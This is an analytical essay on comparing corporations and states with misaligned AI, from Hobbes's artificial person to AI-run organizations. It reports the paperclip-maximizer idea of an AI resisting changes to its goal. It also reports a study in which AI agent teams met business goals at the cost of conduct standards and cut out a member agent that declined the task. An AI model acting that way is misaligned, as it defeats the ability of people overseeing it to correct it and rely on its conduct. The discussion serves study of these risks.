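# Corporations, states and superintelligence: where the comparison fails for AI-run organizations

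## The comparison between corporations, states and misaligned AI

Corporations and states are organizations of people that act as single bodies. A company can own land, sign contracts and stand trial in its own name, and a state can levy taxes, borrow money and go to war. Many writers on artificial intelligence have compared these organizations with AI systems that escape human control. The simplest version of the comparison is that corporations and states pursue their own goals, have more power than any individual, and sometimes harm the people they were created to benefit. A powerful AI system with the wrong goals would fit the same description. Robert Miles, in *Why not just think of AGI like a corporation*, a video on AI safety, sums up the view as "a kind of misaligned superintelligence" and notes that people who accept it draw opposite conclusions from it.

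The comparison is older than modern AI. Thomas Hobbes described the state as an artificial person in 1651. In 1950, the mathematician Norbert Wiener called bureaus, armies and corporations "machines of flesh and blood" in *The Human Use of Human Beings*. He warned that people who hand their decisions to such machines, or to metal ones, must first ask the right questions.

### Corporations as artificial agents

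The computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers argued in *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures* (2012) that corporations meet the definition of an intelligent agent that AI researchers use for their own programs. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook defines an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators. A corporation takes in information, has goals, makes plans and spends resources to carry them out. Kuipers put companies in the same genus as non-profits, trade unions, churches and governments, so the comparison also covers states.

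The textbook definition is loose enough to cover a thermostat, so the argument depends mostly on a further claim, that a large corporation's goals belong to the corporation and not to whoever runs it. Kuipers's evidence was that Apple fired its founder, Steve Jobs, in 1985, which could not have happened if Jobs and Apple were the same agent. He granted that one can also describe the event as politics among Apple's senior managers, but he saw that politics as how a corporation reaches a decision, much as competing signals in a brain settle on one action. The case shows that Apple was distinct from Jobs, but not that it was distinct from the directors and managers who prevailed over him.

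Kuipers also wrote that a corporation cannot feel shame or guilt, so it has no conscience of its own, although the people in it do. He hoped that companies might learn to draw on their members' moral sense. Most of a corporation's knowledge is also in the minds of its staff. American courts let directors consider employees, customers and the community if they can justify the decision by the shareholders' long-term interest, so Kuipers rejected the common belief that the law obliges companies to put profit above everything. He thought the danger of AI systems taking over the world was very small.

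Five years later, the science-fiction writer Charles Stross made a darker version of the argument in *Dude, you broke the Future!*, a talk to a hackers' congress in Leipzig. He described corporations as "very old, very slow" AIs and said that artificial intelligence had arrived between 1553 and 1844, the year the British Parliament first let people register a company for a fee. Cory Doctorow, who wrote up the talk for Boing Boing, said that he and the writer Ted Chiang held the same view.

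Stross argues that every company has an overt goal, such as building cars or selling life insurance, and an implicit goal of earning revenue. A company that earns nothing goes bankrupt, or a larger one takes it over. Companies usually earn revenue by pursuing the overt goal, but managers sometimes try to change their company's surroundings instead. Stross's main example is the car industry, where carmakers used lobbying and sometimes bribery to obtain laws that favoured cars over buses and trams. Together with the oil, insurance and road-building businesses, they formed a system in which accidents killed about 1.25 million people a year. He credits regulators with seat belts and crumple zones, but criticises them for recruiting from the industries they oversee and for making rules years too late.

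Stross qualified the comparison in two ways. He said that real companies have several aims at once, including whatever the people currently in charge want. He also said that the existing checks on corporations would work even worse against "true AIs", because such AIs change too fast for the law to keep up. He was speaking in 2017, before AI systems could do ordinary office work, and he did not expect human-like, self-directed AI any time soon.

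### The paperclip maximizer, misalignment and superintelligence

Stross said that corporations were already "paperclip maximizers". The term comes from a thought experiment that the philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). Bostrom imagined an extremely capable AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It would resist any attempt to change its goal, since a changed goal would mean fewer paperclips, and it would turn first the Earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip factories. It would harm people because they are in the way or consist of useful material, not out of malice. *The superintelligent will* (Bostrom, 2012) later stated the two general claims behind the thought experiment, that almost any level of intelligence can go together with almost any final goal, and that agents with very different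 final goals will tend to pursue similar intermediate ones, such as acquiring resources.

An AI can end up with the wrong goal because its designers ask for the wrong thing, as in most retellings of the story, or because they ask for the right thing but the process that produces the AI instils something else. LessWrong's encyclopedia entry *Squiggle Maximizer* credits the first mention of the thought experiment to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has since said that he had the second danger in mind. Stross's companies resemble the second case, because founders set up a firm to make cars, but the firms that survive competition are the ones that make money.

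*Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026) describes misalignment as a difference between the objective an AI agent optimizes and the interests of its human principal, the person it acts for. That definition is too narrow for organizations, because a company can serve its shareholders faithfully and still poison a river. In the wider sense used here, an organization or AI system is misaligned when it pursues outcomes that its intended beneficiaries, or the other people it affects, do not want. Such misalignment is common and often minor, and how much harm it does depends on what the organization or system is able to do.

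A superintelligence is a system that far outperforms the best humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. Bostrom's 2003 definition mentions scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills, and it allows the system to be one computer, a network of computers or living tissue. Organizations do things that no member could do alone. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* gives the example of a hospital, which treats many more kinds of illness than any one person in it could. Bostrom nevertheless denied that corporations are superintelligences, arguing that they are too loosely integrated and do worse than single humans in many fields. He later distinguished several kinds of superintelligence, and AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* points out that corporations come closest to the collective kind.

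### How an argument from analogy works

Anyone who draws a conclusion about AI from the record of corporations and states is arguing by analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* describes the usual form of such an argument as follows. If a source resembles a target in certain known respects, and the source has some further feature, then the target plausibly has that feature too. For example, in 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid observed that the other planets orbit the sun and turn on their axes as the Earth does, and that several have moons. He thought it "not unreasonable" to suppose that, like the Earth, they support life.

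Counting resemblances is a poor way to judge an argument by analogy, because a resemblance may have no connection with the conclusion. The philosopher Peter Achinstein pointed out that "has the same colour as", applied to swans, follows the same logical rules as "is congruent with", applied to line segments. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but nobody would infer from this resemblance that congruent line segments do too.

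Differences need the same scrutiny as similarities. The philosopher Paul Bartha proposed in 2010 that an argument from analogy must meet two conditions. First, the known similarities must be clearly connected, in the source, to the further feature being inferred. Second, the target must not lack anything on which that connection depends, since that would be a critical disanalogy. Mars is redder than the Earth, which has no bearing on life, but it is also much colder and drier, which counts heavily against Reid's conclusion.

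In this comparison, the source is a corporation or state that people run, and the target is a misaligned AI system or an organization that AI systems run. The known similarities are that both have their own goals, great power and some record or prospect of harm. The inferred feature depends on who is arguing. Someone who finds the comparison reassuring infers that people will manage to live with powerful misaligned AI, since they have lived with corporations for centuries. Someone who finds it alarming infers that AI will override human interests, as corporations have sometimes done.

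Whether a difference matters therefore depends on which inference is in question. A company stores its knowledge in brains and filing cabinets, and an AI system in computer memory, but this affects neither inference unless it changes what each can do. If people have coped with corporations partly because corporations act slowly enough for courts to catch up, however, the reassuring inference fails for a much faster successor. Speed does not affect the more modest conclusion that an artificial body can pursue goals which no individual in it chose.

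### AI-run organizations

An AI-run organization is a firm, agency or army in which AI systems do most of the work and make most of the decisions. An organization can become AI-run gradually.

Suppose a regional mortgage lender employs a few hundred people. They take applications from house buyers, check incomes, value houses, set interest rates, collect payments, and repossess houses when owners fall too far behind. The shareholders want profit, the borrowers want loans they can repay, and a regulator licenses the business. The lender can do serious harm without breaking into anyone's home or computer, for example by steering borrowers into needlessly expensive loans or turning down creditworthy applicants from certain neighbourhoods.

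1. People use AI tools. Software reads payslips and drafts letters, and a human underwriter decides on every loan.
2. AI systems do most of the work under human managers. AI agents assess applications, set rates and chase late payments. A human head of credit writes the lending rules, checks a sample of the decisions and rules on the awkward cases.
3. AI systems also manage, while people own the firm and sit on its board. An AI system now writes the lending rules, designs new loans and assigns work to other AI systems. The directors meet every few months, read reports that AI systems have prepared, and can still replace the management.
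4. No person has effective control. Perhaps the lender belongs to another AI-run company. Perhaps it still has a human board, whose members can neither follow what the firm does nor reverse it.

People still run the lender at degree 1, and AI systems run it at degrees 3 and 4. Degree 2 is doubtful, because a manager who approves nine hundred decisions in a morning has not really made them. The scale also applies to public bodies. In an army at degree 3, AI systems would plan and command operations under a human defence minister.

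People have discussed Degree 4 for some time. Kuipers imagined a corporation, "perhaps in the financial industry", with no human workers or even shareholders, and thought companies might plausibly work towards it if they saw human labour purely as a means. *How to Count AIs* (2026) goes further and proposes a legal form for AI agents, the "A-corp". The law could confiscate an A-corp's assets or dissolve it.

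In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a consultancy in which AI agents worked as managers, specialists and interns, emailing one another to produce a business proposal. They compared its proposals with those of a single agent that used the same model. One of the ten consulting tasks, modelled on an American enforcement case over discriminatory lending, was to raise a regional bank's market presence and profit margins. The researchers also gave two programming tasks to a separate AI software team.

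Across the twelve tasks, the teams met the business goals better than single agents did, but adhered less closely to the standards of conduct that Anthropic, the model's developer, had trained it to follow. On a seven-point scale of adherence, single agents running Claude Opus 4.1 scored 2.92 points higher than the teams. Part of the gap arose because single agents refused the task more often, but 2.27 points remained after the researchers excluded refusals. In the consultancy, when one agent declined to take part, the others stopped emailing it and continued the task.

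The result matters for the lender because it suggests that a firm's managers cannot infer how a whole AI team will behave from tests of its members. The evidence is limited, though. Shen and colleagues chose tasks in which profit conflicts with good conduct, and the consultancy only wrote proposals, so no real borrower lost a house. Shen and colleagues also do not claim that every model shows the gap.

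### Six restraints on human-run organizations

A restraint is a feature of human-run organizations that limits the harm they do, whatever their goals. Six restraints are relevant to the comparison. First, employees and officials differ in judgement and conscience, and some of them object, refuse orders, warn outsiders or resign. Second, organizations depend on people and can do little if their workers, soldiers or taxpayers withhold labour or money. Third, owners and staff also live in the world outside the organization, so they and their families have to live with part of any damage it does. Fourth, human organizations are slow because their decisions depend on meetings, paperwork and working hours, and the delay gives other people time to notice and respond. Fifth, states can legally charter, regulate, fine and dissolve companies. Sixth, organizations can cease to exist, as when firms fail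 and competitors take their place.

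## What people have used the comparison to argue

Miles sorts the people who accept the comparison into three camps, which he says divide mostly along political lines. The first concludes that corporations threaten human values and need much tighter control, or should not exist. The second points to the growth in wealth over the last two centuries, thinks the side effects were minor, and sees no reason to worry about AI. The third thinks that people control corporations well enough, and that this experience might help them control AI. Miles debates only the third camp.

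His sorting leaves out writers such as Stross, who treat corporations as a warning about AI. Adding their argument makes four. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. Arguments from analogy are rarely valid as people state them, but it helps to ask what extra premise would make them valid, because that premise is usually the one in dispute.

### Corporations as the real danger

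Chiang (2017), in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, discussed Elon Musk's example of an AI that is given the job of picking strawberries, keeps redesigning itself to do the job better, and ends up covering the Earth in strawberry fields. Chiang found it odd that a machine could solve problems no human could and yet never consider whether its plan was a good idea. He concluded that such machines already existed and that "we just call them corporations". The people who run a company can reflect on what they are doing, but he argued that capitalism does not reward them for it and gradually erodes the ability. One of his examples is Uber, which wanted more drivers with new cars. It persuaded people with bad credit to take out car loans and deducted the payments from their earnings.

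His argument runs roughly as follows.

1. The AI that technologists fear would pursue one goal without limit and ignore the damage.
2. Technology companies already behave in this way.
3. Technologists fear such an AI because they imagine it in the image of their own companies.
4. So the fear does not reflect a real threat from AI, and the companies are the real danger.

Chiang also considered a more cynical explanation, that technology companies spread fear of AI to distract from their own conduct. He rejected it because Mark Zuckerberg, who had an obvious motive to spread such fear, was complacent about AI. Chiang thought the fears were "probably genuine" but came from people who could not see moderation as a virtue.

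The psychiatrist Scott Alexander replied on his blog, Slate Star Codex, in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*. He agreed that the resemblance exists: evolution optimizes for reproduction, capitalism for money and politics for electability, and he expected future AI systems to join them as "non-human optimizers". But he rejected the inference drawn from it. Fusion power plants resemble stars, he wrote, but nobody would argue that stars are the real fusion plants and that people will therefore never have fusion power. If anything, a working example of the same mechanism makes the new thing more believable.

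Alexander also objected to diagnosing projection, the habit of attributing one's own faults to others. He described amateur therapists who hear a patient say that her husband hates their children, decide that she unconsciously hates them herself, and are shocked when the husband turns out to be abusing the children. Anyone who looks for resemblances between a theory and its supporters will find some, as Alexander showed by explaining black holes as Einstein's image of superstar physicists, who suck up resources that should go to the humanities. He added that the worry about AI started with Bostrom, in Oxford, and Yudkowsky, not in Silicon Valley. Even if it had started there, the origin of a belief would not settle whether it is true.

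Some readers replied in the comments that Alexander had missed the point. One of them, komponisto, took Chiang to mean that capitalism is dangerous for the same kinds of reasons that technology billionaires think AI is dangerous. On this reading, Chiang did not claim that AI is safe. Another reader added that profit-seeking companies are the most likely to build advanced AI, so their conduct is part of the risk from AI.

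These readers were partly right. Most of the essay is about companies, and Chiang ends by asking them to behave better without abandoning capitalism. But he also wrote that he was not worried about a superintelligent AI "waking up". Olsen's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show* reports that Chiang later argued against the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which AI programs design better and better versions of themselves. He thought the idea became less plausible the more one examined its assumptions.

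The 2017 essay gives little evidence about AI itself. Chiang noted that the techniques behind AlphaGo Zero, a program that had taught itself to play Go, were no use for physical tasks such as cooking eggs, but he was judging the AI of that year. He also said superintelligence was so poorly defined that one could just as well imagine a benevolent genie, or a mathematician that only proves theorems. One of Alexander's readers replied that if superintelligence could take any form, there are no grounds to expect a safe one. Another replied that a powerful machine whose only goal was to prove theorems might have reason to turn human bodies into more computing material.

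Chiang's account of companies also weakens his objection to the strawberry example. He holds that a company can pursue its goal without reflecting, even though the people in it are capable of reflection. If so, a very capable AI could do the same.

Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an article in an online reference work on AI alignment, calls it "derailing" to claim that corporations are the real danger without first arguing that superintelligence is harmless or sufficiently improbable. Without that argument, Chiang's comparison supports only the conclusion that companies are dangerous, and AI could be dangerous too. A 2017 article in Common Dreams accepted that futurists were right to worry about superintelligence and criticized them only for overlooking the corporation.

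A recent version of the argument leaves out the claim that fears of AI are projection. Schneier on Security's *Separating AI’s Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* (2026) quotes Chiang's 2021 remark that "most fears about AI are best understood as fears about capitalism". In its example, a medical practice could use an AI assistant to give each doctor more time with patients, or to give one doctor five times as many patients and lay off the other four. The essay argues that market incentives will decide which happens, so it recommends taxing profits, enforcing antitrust law and making companies pay AI's energy costs. It also opposes a pause in AI research. It lists technical problems such as flattery and false confidence, but does not discuss whether people could lose control of an AI system. Its case against a pause depends on that question, though its reforms might be worthwhile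 either way.

### Survival as evidence of safety

Miles's second camp starts from the same resemblance and finds it comforting.

1. Corporations are misaligned superintelligences.
2. People have survived corporations and become much richer with them.
3. Superintelligent AI will affect people as corporations have.
4. So people will survive superintelligent AI and become richer with it.

Edge's *I, For One, Welcome Our Superintelligent Machine Overlords* calls corporations "sociopaths" that have done great damage, but also a great force for good, because they compete to provide products and mostly obey the law. Boards already delegate much of their power, and the essay predicts that they will delegate more and more of it to computers until computers run the world. Life under machine-run corporations, it argues, would be much like life now, with cheaper goods and more leisure.

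As set out above, the argument is valid, but the third premise assumes most of what the camp wants to prove. Arbital classes the reasoning as "precedented therefore harmless". One could argue in the same way that a supernova is no worse than a bonfire, since both give off heat and people have long lived with bonfires. The article also mentions the noncentral fallacy, which means treating something like the typical members of its category although it differs from them in the respect that matters. For example, calling a supermarket chain a superintelligence can make superintelligence sound about as alarming as a supermarket chain. A related mistake is "reference class tennis", in which each side picks the group of past cases that suits it. One side might compare AI with companies, and the other with the arrival of humans among less intelligent animals.

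Arbital says the charge of fallacy holds only to the extent that the differences between corporations and superintelligences bear on the question being asked. The article lists many such differences, including that an AI could think much faster than people and could run perfectly cooperative copies of itself. Someone who thinks those differences are unimportant may be wrong about the facts, but they commit no fallacy by relying on the precedent.

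The premise about survival is also weaker than it sounds. Humanity has survived corporations, but many individuals have not, as Stross's figures on road deaths illustrate. Quiet Babylon's *The Singularity Already Happened; We Got Corporations* raises the separate possibility that pursuing profit was for a long time nearly, but not exactly, the same as improving people's lives. If so, past prosperity shows that the two went together under past conditions, and a more powerful profit-seeker might find ways to make money that leave people worse off.

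The Edge essay does give a reason to expect the good record to continue. It argues that the first superintelligent machines will be expensive to run, so they will have to earn money, and that they will earn it by serving people, "at least for a while". This is a better argument than precedent alone because it names a mechanism, but it gives the machines a reason to treat people well only while people are their customers.

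Thompson (2025), an economist at the University of Mississippi, made a more formal argument of this kind. He modelled an acquisitive superintelligence that could take everything people have. If people can flee to a rival superintelligence, competition limits how much each one takes. If a single superintelligence has trapped them, it still has what economists call an encompassing interest in their output. A ruler who expects to stay in power can collect more over time by leaving people enough to keep producing than by taking everything at once. Thompson concludes that the superintelligence stops short of taking everything under "surprisingly weak conditions". For a monopolist, the important condition is that human output is worth having. This is true for a king who taxes farmers, but may not be for an AI that can do the farmers' work itself at lower cost.

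### Governing AI as people have governed companies

Besides relying on companies' self-interest, people passed laws against fraud and pollution, set up regulators, and gave courts the power to punish offenders. Many people in Miles's third camp find this reassuring.

1. Corporations are powerful agents whose goals differ from the public's.
2. Laws, courts and regulators have kept them under control.
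3. What has controlled corporations will also control superintelligent AI.
4. So people will be able to control superintelligent AI.

Miles attributes a more modest conclusion to this camp, that people "can learn something" from corporations about controlling AI. That is easier to defend because people can learn from failures too. The proposal for A-corps, whose assets the law could seize, goes further by applying a tool for companies directly to AI agents.

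Not everyone agrees that people have controlled corporations. Chiang found it ironic that technologists proposed to build "friendly" superintelligences when society had done nothing to ensure that Facebook's and Amazon's goals served the public good. The disagreement is partly about how much control is enough. Control has been good enough to prevent companies from killing everyone, but much less successful at preventing monopolies and pollution.

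The tools may not transfer to AI. Arbital notes that many of the pressures on a corporation act directly on its directors and managers, who may face legal sanctions or public disgrace even when the company would profit from an offence. The threat of prison, for example, deters a chief executive. If an AI system makes the decision instead, the law needs another form of deterrence, or a person who can answer for a decision they may not have understood. The argument therefore depends on how each tool works and whether it can work fast enough.

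### Corporations as a warning

The fourth argument uses the harm that companies do as evidence about AI.

1. Corporations optimize for goals that leave out much of what people value, and they harm people as a result.
2. Superintelligent AI will also optimize for goals that leave out much of what people value.
3. It will be faster and more capable than corporations.
4. So it will harm people more than corporations do.

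Stuart Russell, whose textbook definition of an agent Kuipers borrowed, made this kind of argument in a Financial Times column that the NZ Herald republished. He described the fossil fuel industry as an AI system whose fixed objective is profit. He said that it has human components but works as a machine, and that it "has outwitted the rest of the human race". Russell thinks the mistake is giving any powerful system a fixed objective, so he wants AI programs that periodically ask people what they want.

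Dominic Leggett's conference paper *Feeding the Beast* (2021) starts from a similar point but reaches a different conclusion. Leggett defines a computer as anything that turns inputs into outputs according to rules, as a market does with offers and contracts. In his account, three features turn corporate capitalism into a machine that maximizes the return on capital. Limited liability lets investors ignore any harm beyond the loss of their stake, the law makes managers put shareholders first, and competition gives more capital to the most ruthless firms. Leggett argues that this machine also has the drives Bostrom expects of a superintelligence. For example, it protects itself by influencing politicians and the media, and it constantly acquires resources and data.

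Leggett therefore thinks that a superintelligence may already exist and be threatening humanity, which puts him closer to Chiang than to Stross. But he does not treat fear of computers as a distraction, because he thinks computers strengthen the existing machine by helping companies predict and manipulate people's behaviour, pay less for labour and influence politics. The legal step is the weakest part of his account because, as Kuipers pointed out, American courts allow directors to consider other interests. Competition between firms could produce much of the same pressure without a legal duty.

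The argument from warning has a gap similar to the one in the argument from survival. Companies have done both good and harm. If greater ability multiplies the harm, it may also multiply the good, and a more capable system may cause fewer accidents. The record of companies proves that such misalignment can happen, but it doesn't establish how often it will happen in AI. AI developers might give their systems better goals than firms get from the market.

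The argument becomes stronger if restraints on human-run organizations have limited the harm they do. An AI with equally bad goals but without those restraints would then do more harm, and the good record of companies would not be reassuring. If companies have instead done limited harm because profit usually comes from giving people what they want, AI-run companies might do about as well as human-run ones as long as people remain their customers. The arguments from survival, governance and warning all depend on which explanation is closer to the truth.

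### Markets, bureaucracies and AI as social technologies

Other writers accept the comparison but deny that any of the things compared is an agent. The statistician Cosma Shalizi wrote in *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010), on his blog Three-Toed Sloth, that the Singularity had already happened. The term usually means a future moment when machines surpass human intelligence and transform the world. Shalizi thought it better described the industrial revolution, when the market and modern bureaucracy, which he saw as "vast, inhuman" systems for processing information, took over much of human life. The economist Brad DeLong likewise calls markets, bureaucracies and democracies "slow-AI" systems in *Before ChatGPT, There Were Markets, Ministries, & Meritocracies* (2025).

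The political scientist Henry Farrell developed the idea with Shalizi after ChatGPT appeared. *Shoggoths amongst us* (Farrell, 2023) argues that markets, bureaucracy, democracy and large language models (the systems behind chatbots) all condense more knowledge than any one person could hold. A maker of car batteries does not need to know how lithium is mined, because the price conveys the information the maker needs. Officials sort complicated lives into standard categories, and opinion polls reduce millions of people's views to a few numbers. Large language models similarly condense written text. Farrell concludes that they will not rise up against people "any more (or any less)" than markets, bureaucracy and democracy already have.

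In *AI as Social Technology*, a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute (2026), Farrell and Shalizi call it a category error to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making. They would rather study what the summaries leave out and who gains from the omissions. For example, merchants in nineteenth-century Chicago sorted grain into broad grades so that buyers did not have to inspect it. The owners of grain elevators mixed just enough good grain into poor grain to raise its grade. Farmers felt cheated but found it hard to explain how. Farrell and Shalizi expect AI to produce similar disputes, and they make a "hesitant bet" that bureaucracies using AI will be harder to control than either enthusiasts or critics think.

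Their account helps explain harms that nobody intended, such as when a lender's software misjudges unusual borrowers. It gives less support to the view that people can stop worrying about AI agents. A language model may have no intentions of its own, but developers can give it tools and a task. Shen and colleagues did this in their AI consultancy, which pursued a business goal whether or not any model in it wanted anything. Systems without intentions can also do harm, since on Farrell's own account markets have no intentions and can still ruin people.

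Shalizi also pointed out a difference within the family in *On Shoggothim* (2023), another post on Three-Toed Sloth. Markets, corporations and states take in the products of human intelligence, he wrote, and they "actually run on human beings" as well. A bureaucracy whose officials were AI systems would no longer run on human beings. If markets and ministries have been tolerable partly because people operate them, we can infer little about such a bureaucracy from their record.

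### The choice of corporations over governments and religions

Nornagest, a reader of Alexander's post, at first found Stross's comparison insightful, but then decided that singling out corporations took a lot of motivated reasoning. Another reader wrote that bad incentives cause harm under every economic system, and probably more under those that use state force more freely. Governments and religions also pursue goals, outlive their members and sometimes treat people terribly. A writer who applies the comparison only to companies may be choosing evidence to suit a dislike of business.

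The complaint is fair when applied to Chiang, who looks to government for oversight without asking whether governments have the same fault. It does not apply to Kuipers, who counted churches and governments among his artificial creatures, or to Farrell and Shalizi, who include democracy. Edge's essay takes the opposite view to Chiang's and considers superintelligence much more hazardous in the hands of governments than in those of corporations, because governments write their own laws and can use torture and war to survive.

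Including states makes the record of survival look worse. In Maoist China, as Farrell and Shalizi recount, provincial statistics exaggerated the harvests, the central authorities took crops based on those figures, and more than 30 million people starved. The same case strengthens the argument from warning, since a state misinformed about its own harvests did more damage than most companies could. Including states weakens the argument from governance most. Companies answer to states, but no regulator licenses a state, and when its own citizens cannot restrain it, other states often have few options left except sanctions or war.

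## The state as an artificial person, from Hobbes to AI

When people first compared the state to a machine, the most complex machine most of them knew was a clock. In *Leviathan*, published shortly after the English Civil War, Hobbes suggested that automata, which "move themselves by springs and wheels", could be said to have an artificial life. He described the heart as a spring, the nerves as strings and the joints as wheels. He concluded that people can imitate nature's best work, man, and have done so by making the state, an "artificial man" that is taller and stronger than a natural one and exists to protect them.

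In Hobbes's account of this body, sovereignty, the supreme power to govern, is the soul. Magistrates are the joints, and reward and punishment are the nerves that move them to do their duty. The wealth of the state's members is its strength, the advisers who tell it what it needs to know are its memory, and civil war is its death. Unlike a clock, the state is made of people, and Hobbes wrote that man is both its "matter" and its "artificer", or maker.

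### How a multitude becomes one person

Hobbes begins to explain how thousands of people who disagree can do a single thing, such as declare war, in chapter 16, *Of Persons, Authors, and Things Personated*. He defines a person as anyone whose words and actions count either as their own or as representing someone or something else. He took the idea from the theatre, where the Latin *persona* meant an actor's disguise or mask. In Hobbes's terms, an actor speaks and acts for another, and the author owns those words and actions and must answer for them. Authority is the right to do something, which the actor receives from the author.

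Suppose a shipowner appoints a captain, who agrees to carry a cargo. If the agreement falls within the captain's commission, it binds the owner as fully as if the owner had made it. If it exceeds the commission, the owner owes nothing. If the captain only pretended to have authority, the agreement binds him alone, because he is its only author. In *Hobbes and the Purely Artificial Person of the State* (1999), the historian Quentin Skinner traces the theory to Roman law, which made the owners of ships and shops liable for what their captains and managers did.

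Some things can have a representative but cannot appoint one. An overseer can act for a bridge and a rector for a church, but their authority comes from the bridge's owner or the church's governors. Young children have guardians for the same reason. Hobbes said an idol "is nothing", but even the pagan gods held property through officers whom the state appointed.

He applied these rules to the state in chapter 17, *Of the Causes, Generation, and Definition of a Common-Wealth*.

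1. A multitude is naturally many and not one. Bees and ants cooperate without a government because the common good and the private good are the same for them. People compete for honour, and many of them think they could govern better than whoever is in charge.
2. Each person agrees with every other person to give up the right of self-government to one man or one assembly, on condition that the others do the same.
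3. That man or assembly, the sovereign, now represents everyone. Each subject is an author of whatever the sovereign does for their peace and defence.
4. The multitude has become one person because it has one representative. Hobbes located its unity in "the Representer", not in the people represented.

Skinner points out that in Hobbes's theory, people who authorize a representative take on two duties. They must answer for what the representative does, and they must not interfere with it. Supporters of Parliament had argued that a people who set up a king could also remove him. Hobbes replied that subjects who accuse their sovereign of injustice are accusing themselves, since they authorized his acts.

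The procedure makes the sovereign strong but not necessarily wise. Everyone has promised to obey, so the sovereign can use their combined force to frighten each of them into keeping the peace. The subjects submit their judgements to the sovereign's rather than combining them into a better one. Hobbes wanted to stop people from fighting over whose judgement should prevail, and even a mediocre decision does that if everyone obeys it.

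### Skinner and Runciman on the person of the state

Hobbes's wording leaves it unclear what kind of person the state is. In chapter 16 of *Leviathan*, he first applies the term "artificial person" to representatives, which would make the king an artificial person and leave the state without a category. Simendić (2018), in *Persona Civitatis and Thomas Hobbes's Definition of a Commonwealth*, notes that *Leviathan* compares the commonwealth to an artificial man but never to an artificial person. Skinner prefers Hobbes's later works, which apply the term to whoever is represented. He calls the state a "purely artificial person", meaning one that can act only through a representative and cannot appoint that representative itself.

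Skinner denied that the state is a fictitious person. A theater audience only pretends that an actor's deeds are Agamemnon's, but when a sovereign makes a law, the state really has made it, and people go to prison for breaking it. The authorization is also real, because the members of the multitude own the rights they hand over and have dominion over the state. They have this dominion because they brought the state into being, as Hobbes thought a mother had dominion over her infant.

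The political theorist David Runciman disagreed in *What kind of person is Hobbes's state?* (2000). He held that the state is a person by fiction, although it is also a person in the real world. *Lechner on Leviathan on a Leash* explains that Runciman's state resembles people who cannot act for themselves. Hobbes's text gives Runciman some support, since it introduces the church, hospital and bridge as examples of things that can be "represented by Fiction". Skinner had called that phrase misleading, but he later accepted Runciman's view.

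The two of them disagreed less about politics than about what "fiction" implies. Both thought the state can do nothing unless someone acts for it. *The two faces of personhood* goes further, arguing that Hobbes's state is not an agent at all. The state is like the client an estate agent acts for. If Hobbes recognized any corporate agents, according to the article, they were representative assemblies. In *Reply to Critics*, Fleming thinks an advantage of a Hobbesian theory is that it lets us hold states responsible without supposing they have wills or intentions of their own.

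### The discursive dilemma

An assembly needs a way to reach decisions. Hobbes's rule was that the majority speaks for the whole, because its votes cancel the minority's and leave some over. He saw that an assembly with an even number of members can tie, and that one in which everyone has a veto may be unable to act. Majority voting has another problem, which is central to the theory of group agents developed by the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit. A group agent is an organization that forms judgements and goals, and acts on them, in ways that can't be reduced to those of any one member.

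Suppose the mortgage lender described earlier has three directors, and its managers propose a new kind of loan. The directors agree that they should approve it if it is both lawful and profitable, and otherwise reject it. They vote as follows.

| | Is it lawful? | Is it profitable? | Should we approve it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
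| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The board's judgments are inconsistent even though each director's are consistent. In separate votes, each two to one, the board finds that the plan is lawful and that it is profitable. Under the agreed rule, it should therefore approve the plan, but it has just rejected it by two votes to one. In this situation, known as the discursive dilemma, the board cannot explain to a shareholder why it rejected a plan that it considers lawful and profitable.

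The directors can resolve the difficulty by voting only on whether the plan is lawful and whether it is profitable, and letting the decision follow from those votes. The board then approves a plan that two of its three directors oppose. They can instead vote only on the plan and make the board's reasons fit the result, but then the board must deny either that the plan is lawful or that it is profitable, and two of the three directors will disagree with either denial. Or they can let one director decide everything, which keeps the board consistent but gives the other two no say. Unless they do this, the board's view on at least one question must differ from the majority's.

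A board that votes on each condition separately can even approve a plan that every director thinks it should reject. This happens if there is a third condition, that the lender can afford the plan, and each of the three directors doubts a different condition. All three then oppose the plan, but each condition still passes by two votes to one.

List (2021) reports in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* that formal impossibility results generalize the point. A group's judgements can depend entirely on its members' judgements taken together. But its judgement on a particular question is not generally determined by the members' views on that question alone, as it would be under majority voting. To be consistent, a group therefore needs judgements of its own.

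The voting dilemma is better evidence for corporate agency than Kuipers's story about Apple firing Steve Jobs, which might only show that some managers beat another. In the dilemma nobody wins, and the board may still do what none of its members wanted. However, the dilemma arises only when the votes fall in certain patterns, and the directors can change their voting procedure whenever they like. The example supports the claim that an organization can reach conclusions its members reject, but not that it will resist when they try to change those conclusions.

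### Group agents as a kind of AI

List also argues from the practice of social science. Economists treat firms as agents that maximize profit, and scholars of international relations modelled the Cold War as a game between two strategic players. If we cannot explain what firms and states do without treating them as agents, he argues, we have provisional grounds for thinking that they are agents, just as physicists have grounds for believing in electromagnetic fields. Not every group is an agent. Pedestrians on a street are not, and neither are workers on strike, who cooperate but still act as individuals. The argument from social science is weaker than the one from the directors' votes, since a model can be useful even if it misdescribes how a firm makes decisions.

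According to List, an agent needs a representation of how things are, a goal for how they should be, and the ability to act on both. A person who believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants tea and goes to get it meets all three conditions. A robot or a company can meet them too. List therefore suggests that group agents, such as companies, are a special case of AI whose hardware is social instead of electronic.

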